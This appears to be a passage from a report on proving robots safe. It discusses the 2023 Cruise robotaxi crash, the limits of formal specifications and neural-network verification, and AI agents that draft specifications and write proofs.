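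The yard vehicle shows why Zheng and colleagues consider "do not harm humans" too vague to formalise and pixels too low-level. The phrase doesn't specify whether startling a worker counts as harm, or how large a risk to one person justifies braking hard enough to injure another. A colour image of only 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and no engineer can write down which combinations depict a crouching mechanic.

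### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi waited at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan driven by a person. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of what followed, and released Exponent's analysis, with parts blacked out, in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

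The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The taxi's software recognised her, predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and kept accelerating. She cleared that lane but stopped in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour without braking. The taxi's software had been tracking both of them, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

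The Nissan threw her into the taxi's lane. When she landed, the taxi was about 6.5 metres from where it hit her. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently, but it detected that something occupied the road. It began to brake a quarter of a second before the taxi hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour. Exponent calculated that the taxi could just have avoided her if it had started to brake as she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it.

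The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour, before it stopped for good.

Cruise's software had two main responses to a collision like this one. It could make an emergency stop and stay where it was, or pull over to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on where on the car the impact occurred. Just before the impact, the taxi's body hid all of the woman except a raised leg from the laser sensors, so the software placed her at the side of the taxi instead of in front. It therefore classed the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting that position. One camera had a view of her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software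 briefly detected the legs but did not identify them.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault. A perception error gave the software the wrong position for the woman, and with the correct position it would have chosen the emergency stop. The requirement was also at fault, because the software had enough information to follow a simpler rule: after hitting anything that might be a person, stay still until a human has looked. It had registered a collision, and its collision rules treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person. The simpler rule would have prevented the dragging despite the perception and map errors.

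Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar criticism in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He argues that the taxi should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. They connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be as low as possible.

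He also criticises the car's acceleration towards a woman in a crosswalk. Under California law, drivers must take "all due care" and slow down, or do whatever else is necessary, to protect a pedestrian there. A programmer could easily write the rule "never accelerate while someone is in the crosswalk ahead", but "due care" and "necessary" are much harder to put into code because people are expected to interpret them case by case. Cruise's software instead used a prediction of where the woman would be, which was correct but didn't include what might happen to her there.

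Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect their software to track a pedestrian through such an accident. Koopman replies that developers' feelings about what is reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. He also warns readers to assume that Cruise's reports put the company in the best possible light.

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because they might pull over after a collision when they should stay still. Cruise said the new version would have kept the taxi stationary. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permit. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the vehicles weren't safe for the public, and Cruise had not told officials about the second movement. Lawyers for Cruise, which has since closed, found that staff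 had played or tried to play the full video, but that connection problems probably interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

### Narrow prohibitions and recorded assumptions

One remedy is to replace "do not harm humans" with prohibitions on specific actions. Schumann thinks formal methods are extremely useful for narrow, well-understood properties, such as a program never dividing by zero. "Do not move after a collision until a person has checked" is almost as narrow. It would also cause little delay in the port. If each of the twenty vehicles registers a minor bump every 200 hours, the fleet will stop two or three times a day, and at two minutes per check the port will lose about five minutes a day. On a busy street, however, a taxi that stopped under the same rule might block an ambulance.

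A prohibition of this kind protects people only against the danger it names, and it can conflict with other prohibitions. A yard vehicle that is forbidden to move after a bump might be standing under a container that a crane is lowering. Ten prohibitions make 45 pairs to check for conflicts, and a hundred make 4,950. A computer can check that many if engineers have written the rules formally, which is a good reason to do so even without attempting a proof about the whole vehicle.

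Another remedy is to record every assumption and monitor it while the robot runs. This works well for slow changes, such as brake wear, because a routine stop reveals the problem before an emergency. But the yard vehicle detects an oil patch only when it brakes and slows at just 2.5 metres per second squared, which is too late if a parked truck is 11.41 metres away. The port would need an earlier warning, such as a rain gauge reading, a report of a spill, or a brief test of the brakes before each row.

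Engineers also can't monitor an assumption unless someone has noticed it. Cruise's engineers don't seem to have recorded that pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car. Zheng and colleagues mention future robots that would check whether their requirements still apply in the current situation, but this is a research direction so far.

Even so, a monitor that nobody had designed to detect a trapped pedestrian helped in San Francisco. As the woman's body held back the taxi, one rear wheel's rotation stopped matching that of the others. Software that checked for such discrepancies put the taxi into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact and made it stop. Koopman writes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. General checks that the car is moving as commanded can catch some dangers that no one has listed, although this one acted only after the taxi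 had begun to drag her.

### Specifications drafted by machines

Experts take a long time to write formal specifications, so researchers have asked language models to draft them or to extract them from existing programs and data. Most measurements of how well this works come from ordinary software, where the right answer is usually much clearer than it is for a robot working in a port.

*Intent Formalization* describes an early test on hundreds of real bugs in Java programs. Language models wrote conditions that each program's output should satisfy, and these conditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that newer models produced a grammatically valid specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs tested.

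Less often, a model wrote a specification that the faulty program satisfied, so a verifier would have approved the error. Usually this happened because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. In one part of the study, GPT-5.4-mini produced 17 specifications that copied the mistake and 12 that were merely too weak. In another part, it produced 21 and 13. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote more complicated specifications, and about 42 per cent of its valid ones fell into a category that is hard to interpret.

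A proof can succeed even when the drafted specification is bad. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a small program that swaps capital and lower-case letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it, and the verifier found no errors, although the specification allowed any result for some inputs. The same verifier accepts an empty specification, which every program satisfies. A similar mistake for the yard vehicle would be a rule that its distance from the nearest person must never be negative. A distance can't be negative, so the proof would succeed even if the vehicle could hit someone.

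Asking the model to check its own work helps only partly. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that test cases had already shown to be wrong. It marked 49 of them, or about 26 per cent, as correct.

Better models will probably improve these figures, since *Intent Formalization* reports that GPT-4 wrote clearly better conditions than its predecessor. But some of the difficulty has other causes. *SpecRL* (2026) scores specifications by how tightly they describe a program, and acknowledges that this can't recover an intention missing from the code. A perfect description of Cruise's software would have included pulling over after a side impact. Extracting rules from recordings of human drivers would avoid copying the software's mistakes, but very few recordings would show a driver with someone trapped under the car.

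Language models may be more useful for suggesting questions than for settling requirements. If a model listed a hundred situations in which pulling over might be dangerous, the list would help even if ninety were silly, because engineers could discard those in an afternoon. The error rates above are much more worrying if a maker goes straight from the draft to the proof.

### Asking the people in the robot's way

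Dock workers know things about the port that its engineers don't. A mechanic who read that the yard vehicle stops for anyone "in its lane" might well object that mechanics often crouch at the edge. But most mechanics couldn't read that rule if it were written in temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to turn ordinary sentences into formulas and briefly explain how each part of the sentence maps to part of the formula.

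The explanation could repeat the model's error. A safer method is to show reviewers examples of behaviour that the formula allows. For instance, "always, if a person is in the lane, the vehicle eventually stops" allows the vehicle to run over a worker and stop ten metres later. Reviewers who watch an animation of this can reject the formula without any training in logic. A model checker can generate such examples automatically.

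Reviewers also have their own interests. Before the accident, San Francisco officials had complained that Cruise's stranded cars blocked streets and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly. If so, a reasonable demand from one group led to a requirement that caused someone else's serious injury. A port would have to consult both the truck drivers who want clear lanes and the mechanics who work beside those lanes, and then someone would have to choose between their demands.

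### Whether this counts against proof in particular

A wrong requirement can undermine a test, a monitor or a standard as easily as a proof. Cruise relied on testing, driving experience and fallback manoeuvres rather than proof, and its cars had driven more than five million miles in total. The manoeuvre in which the car dragged the woman was itself a safety measure, of the kind that supporters of runtime assurance want robots to have.

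Testing a vehicle on the actual ground can expose an assumption that nobody knew they were making, because oil reduces braking whether or not anyone has thought of it. An observer can also notice harm that no rule mentions. Someone who sees a yard vehicle drive through a puddle and soak a worker will realise that the specification lacks a rule about puddles, while a prover given the same specification will report success. But the test has to include the oil or the puddle. A vehicle tested only in dry weather will pass, and the assumption about the ground will remain unstated.

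An engineer can't prove that the yard vehicle stops in time without writing down a minimum braking force, and anyone at the port can then ask whether it holds in the rain. Platzer and Quesel found the missing braking condition in the European train specification when an attempted proof failed. Proof is therefore good at exposing the assumptions behind an argument, but testing is better at finding things that engineers forgot to include.

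The difficulty matters more when the specification has to cover more. People can read the assumptions behind "this vehicle stops before a stationary obstacle" in a minute and measure most of them. The difficulty is far greater for the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues, which needs a model of every effect that matters and a formal account of acceptable harm. It is just as great for certifying a care-home humanoid by testing, because the testers would also have to decide what the robot should do when two residents need help at once. The yard vehicle's job is narrow enough for the port to write a useful specification, as Achiam advises, and correct it as workers find gaps.

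## Can proof cover learned controllers and whole robots, and at what cost?

An accurate specification is little use if checking a robot against it would take a computer a thousand years. The braking proof for the port's yard vehicle covers one vehicle, one obstacle and a rule a few lines long. The complete vehicle also has a perception network, a planning program and a radio link, and it shares its lanes with nineteen other vehicles.

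### States multiply across components

A model checker searches every reachable state of a model, and the number of states can be as large as the product of the numbers in its parts, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. Suppose the yard vehicle's software consists of a planner with 12 modes, a job handler with 10, a perception program with 8, a brake controller with 6 and a radio link with 4. Engineers who checked each part separately would have only 40 modes to check, but the parts can combine in 12 × 10 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 23,040 ways. Two vehicles in the same lane have 23,040² combinations, or about 531 million. A computer that checks a million states per second would need nine minutes for two vehicles, about 140 days for three and nearly 9,000 years for four.

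Engineers can shrink the search by treating identical vehicles as interchangeable, since swapping them makes no difference to safety. With three such vehicles, a model checker can skip up to five-sixths of the states, which can cut a 140-day search to about 24 days. Engineers can also merge modes that have no effect on the requirement. They save the most time by checking one vehicle at a time, as Fisher's group did with its rescue robots, and assuming something about the others, such as that none reverses without a signal. Such a check might take a fraction of a second, however many vehicles the port buys. But the engineers have to find an assumption that is strong enough for the proof and true of every other vehicle.

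### How a verifier bounds a neural network

A neural network has no short list of modes to search. It is one long calculation on continuous inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual statement of the problem. For a network Φ, a set X of possible inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

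X contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier can't try them one by one. The problem is also NP-hard, like robot planning.

Verifiers therefore calculate limits on what the network can output. Suppose a toy network receives the yard vehicle's steering error, x, which lies between −1 and 1, and outputs a braking command, y. It has two units of a common type that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

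a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates, at each step of the network, a range that contains every possible value. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is true but too loose to prove the property. The real maximum is 1 because a and b are never positive at the same time, but their separate ranges don't include that information.

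Better verifiers use straight lines that depend on x. Over this range, a is never above (x + 1)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

which proves the property. If straight lines are also too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. When x is positive, b is zero and y equals x. When x is negative, a is zero and y equals −x. Each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. A verifier is practical only if its bounds settle nearly all of these cases without splitting.

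### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Research groups compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

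The largest network, VGG-16, identifies the object in a photograph and has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The verifiers had to prove that it would still give the right label after slight changes to the picture, sometimes to a single pixel and sometimes to all 150,528 pixel values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of these properties.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
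|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Slight pixel changes don't change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements don't change the label | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixel changes don't change the label | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight pixel changes don't change the label | 123 of 200 |
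| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice is acceptable across ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A safe system stays safe from every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 |

The properties proved for the larger networks are much weaker than the table may suggest. For the indoor classifiers, the proofs typically covered a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A yard vehicle at 10 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in a millionth of a second. The safety certificates come closest to what a port operator would want, since they cover every state of a simple controlled system, but the networks in those systems have only a few thousand parameters.

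No verifier proved any of the traffic-sign properties. The 36 counterexamples are still useful, because each gives an engineer an altered picture to inspect and identifies a network that misreads it.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The competition included networks trained this way to sort small pictures into ten classes. One of them labelled 57 per cent of test pictures correctly, and a verifier could guarantee for only 35 per cent that small pixel changes would not alter the label. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of these pictures correctly. Another network in the competition was 84 per cent accurate, with guarantees for 66 per cent, but these covered changes only a quarter as large. A port is unlikely to accept a less accurate detector of people in exchange for a guarantee about small pixel changes.

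Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. But that benchmark leaves out most of the problems that had counterexamples, so it is poor at exposing false proofs. The organisers eventually want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

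### The networks that drive robots

General-purpose robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of the recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters, 22 to 51 times as many as VGG-16, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). A newer group has fewer than 1 billion and runs on consumer graphics cards. *ScaleVLA* (2026) has 552 billion, 4,000 times as many as VGG-16.

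The gap is even wider for transformers, the type of network that vision-language-action models generally use. Transformers combine information from all parts of their input, and they are harder to bound than simpler networks. The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark were deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters has about 40,000 times as many. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds inside GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but only for parts of its first two layers, not for everything it outputs.

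A robot also uses its network repeatedly, and each decision changes what its cameras record next. To cover a whole manoeuvre, a verifier has to carry its bounds from one decision to the next, and they tend to widen. If the bounds widened by 5 per cent at each step and the yard vehicle made ten decisions a second, they would be about 130 times as wide after ten seconds.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, finds that many verification tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of simple types. It predicts that researchers will accept weaker guarantees than today's to check more complex models. That may well be sensible, but an estimate that a robot is very probably safe must meet the same standard of evidence as a test result.

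### Objections to proving a whole robot safe

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests software against properties developers write down and has about a million users. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed far too much for it.

He argued that even a small model with a few billion parameters is much too large to verify usefully, and the 2026 competition supports him. He added that computers round their numbers, so a proof about exact numbers may not apply to the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a counterexample very close to the boundary can pass or fail depending on how a particular computer does the arithmetic. Rounding is an easier problem to solve than size, though, and one verifier, PyRAT, already allows for it when running on an ordinary processor.

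Hatfield-Dodds, like the podcast host Nathan Labenz, objected that the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem to the world model. He would rather engineers ask directly what could go wrong and why. His most extreme example was a proposal to require machines for making DNA to prove each sequence harmless to humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

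Moving the problem can still help if it becomes easier. The braking proof does make it easier, because engineers can measure the brakes. But the proof describes a design, and a real vehicle may have a faulty chip or the wrong brake pads. And if software caused a fifth of a vehicle's serious failures, removing every software error would leave the other four-fifths. Vehicles would therefore still need inspection and maintenance, as welding arms do.

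Supporters of proof reply that engineers can instead verify a small component, such as Fisher's agent or a Simplex monitor. This largely avoids the problem of network size for planning, but not for perception, because the agent or monitor may still depend on a network to find people.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, which probably include recognising a crouching mechanic.

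### What proof has achieved in working systems

Proof has revealed errors in systems that careful engineers had already examined, including the two flaws in the surgical robot's controllers. The best-known software example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the central program that controls other programs' access to a computer's memory and devices. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof effort found another 144.

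The proof took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. At that rate, about 435 lines per person-year, 10 million lines of robot software would take 23,000 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would need only about six person-years of proof with the tools they now had, but even that rate is far too slow for a complete robot. The proof also holds only if the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code work correctly.

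DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how far a small amount of verified software could protect a large machine. Its HACMS programme, which Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards described in *The HACMS program* (2017), hired professional attackers to break into a quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, among other vehicles. At first they easily took control of the quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the critical software with formal methods and used seL4 on the helicopter to separate its programs from one another. In a later test, the attackers began with access to an unverified part of the helicopter's computer. They could crash that part, but they couldn't break out of it or disrupt the flight.

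This is good evidence for proving small components, since much of the helicopter's software had no proof. But HACMS aimed to keep attackers out. Even with no attacker, a yard vehicle with the same protection could run over a mechanic it failed to detect.

Verified software can fail where it connects to unverified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some caused servers to crash or return wrong results.

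They found no errors in the proved protocols themselves, although such errors are common in unverified systems of this kind. The proofs had therefore worked, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code that testers could target. For the yard vehicle, the equivalent would be the code that turns the laser scanner's readings into a distance and the code that turns a braking command into pressure. A proof of the braking rule would not catch an error there, such as scanner code that supplies the distance in feet when the rule uses metres.

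### How widely roboticists use proof

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) selected 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 for *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 checked the robot while it ran, and 18 used theorem proving, in which a person or program builds a logical argument step by step. Their count also includes 32 entries for methods that generate a plan or controller from a specification. Some papers used more than one method.

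An earlier survey by Luckcuck and colleagues (2019), which covered 2007 to 2018, also found that model checking was the most common method. The share of papers that combined different formal methods rose from 13 per cent in that survey to 17 per cent in the one by Azaiez and colleagues. The two surveys are only roughly comparable because Azaiez and colleagues searched more widely. They also searched for model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification by name, which may have inflated the counts for those methods.

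In the newer collection, checks on running robots became much more common after 2013, and theorem proving has grown in recent years. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that state explosion may have led researchers to add theorem proving to model checking. Only 31 of the papers applied formal methods to a component that used machine learning or something similar. Such papers have become more frequent since 2018, but only six appeared in 2024.

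These numbers measure research, and most of the papers may not have affected any robot on sale. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports a survey of 216 practitioners. They generally saw formal methods as useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use. The main obstacles were that the methods didn't scale to large systems and that too few engineers had the necessary skills and education.

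### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mostly to the effort of writing proofs by hand. That effort is now falling quickly because an AI system can propose a proof, read the error messages from a proof checker and try again.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes AI agents that proved every theorem in VeriContest, a public benchmark for software verification. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepted every proof. Cheap models also did well, and Sonnet 5.5 proved the fifty hardest theorems at a low-effort setting. However, the benchmark came with its specifications already written, while someone has to write them from scratch for customers' software, so it is still unclear how much of the success will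 carry over.

Larger projects have become cheaper too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude, plus computer rental. The AI agents ran for 2,153 hours. People guided them with 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day, and half of the prompts were no longer than 13 words.

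The xv6 project's $3,000 contrasts sharply with seL4's 20 person-years, but the projects aren't directly comparable because the kernels differ, the xv6 project could build on years of earlier research, and the $3,000 excludes salaries. Still, a robot maker that could never have afforded a project like seL4 might be able to afford one like the xv6 project for its braking and monitoring software.

AI has also made verification tools easier to build. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 neural-network competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent. It was almost as successful as the winner, settling 3,108 problems on the main track without a recorded error. But it faces the same gap in size as its competitors, and writing proofs quickly doesn't solve the separate problem of bounding billions of parameters.

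A checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents took six weeks to translate CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs, into the Lean proof assistant. Many agents worked in parallel, so a mistranslated definition could spread into other agents' work, and Lean would still accept a valid proof about it. Engineers therefore need to review the statements that matter most, even if they never read the proofs.

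### Keeping a safety case up to date

Cheaper proof is most useful to robot makers if they can repeat it whenever the software changes. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a process that automates much of this work, using templates and existing verification tools rather than AI agents.

An engineer first writes a requirement in a restricted form of English. For the yard vehicle, the requirement might be that after a collision signal the software must not issue a movement command until it receives human approval. A program uses a template to turn the sentence into a formal statement, and another tool checks that statement against a model of the robot's software. The choice of checking tool depends on the requirement, so one model checker can handle the order of events and another can handle probability.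 The result goes into the safety case as evidence for the relevant claim.

If the software model changes, the process can automatically rerun the checks and update the evidence. Someone has to step in only when the requirements change. Yan and colleagues applied the process to an unscrewing robot that adapts to new types of screw, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail-delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire.

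This could reduce the delay when a maker releases software every two weeks and its certifier needs three months. But the certifier would still have to check whether the model matches the software on the vehicle, and the process produces evidence only for requirements that fit its templates.

### Cheaper proofs and the same old brakes

Even if an AI agent can prove the yard vehicle's braking rule in three minutes for a dollar, the engineers still need to measure the minimum braking force. Testing every combination of four surfaces, three loads and two states of tyre wear means 24 sets of tests. With twenty stops per set, at ten minutes a stop, the tests take 80 hours, and a faster prover wouldn't shorten them.

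Making proofs easier to produce can improve the model, because engineers can include details that they would once have left out. For example, on a ramp that falls 3 metres in every 100, gravity reduces braking of 5 metres per second squared to about 4.7, so stopping from 10 metres per second takes about 10.6 metres instead of 10. An agent could spend an afternoon redoing the proof for slopes, worn tyres and walking workers, and report which assumptions each version needs. Somebody would still have to notice that the port has a ramp and measure its slope.

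*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies AI-written mathematics directly to a robot's movements. A language model describes in Lean every acceptable way to do a task, including the goal, the relevant physics and the robot's limits. A separate program searches for a movement that fits this description, and a verifier checks the movement before the robot makes it, so the language model never commands the robot's joints.

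Quantities that the robot can't measure exactly enter as ranges. To lift a cup between two fingers, for example, the robot needs

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force of each finger, m the cup's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the mass is between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms and the friction coefficient is between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case is a heavy, slippery cup, which needs 4.9 newtons. A grip of 6 newtons passes the check for every combination in those ranges.

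In tests on a real robot arm with three kinds of ball, LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts, while the language model GPT-6 Astra completed 5 of 15 when it controlled the arm directly. Fan and colleagues also asked both systems to predict whether each of 30 recorded movements would succeed. LEAP predicted all 30 correctly, while GPT-6 Astra predicted only two correctly. The tasks were small and simple, but the results show that checking actions one at a time can work without any proof about the language model.

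The certificate covers only what the description states. Fan and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that the true scene lies within the estimated ranges or that the robot will follow its commands accurately. If the cup contains water and weighs 0.8 kilograms, holding it takes 6.5 newtons even at the highest friction in the range. The 6-newton grip's certificate for the empty cup would still be valid, but the full cup would slip.
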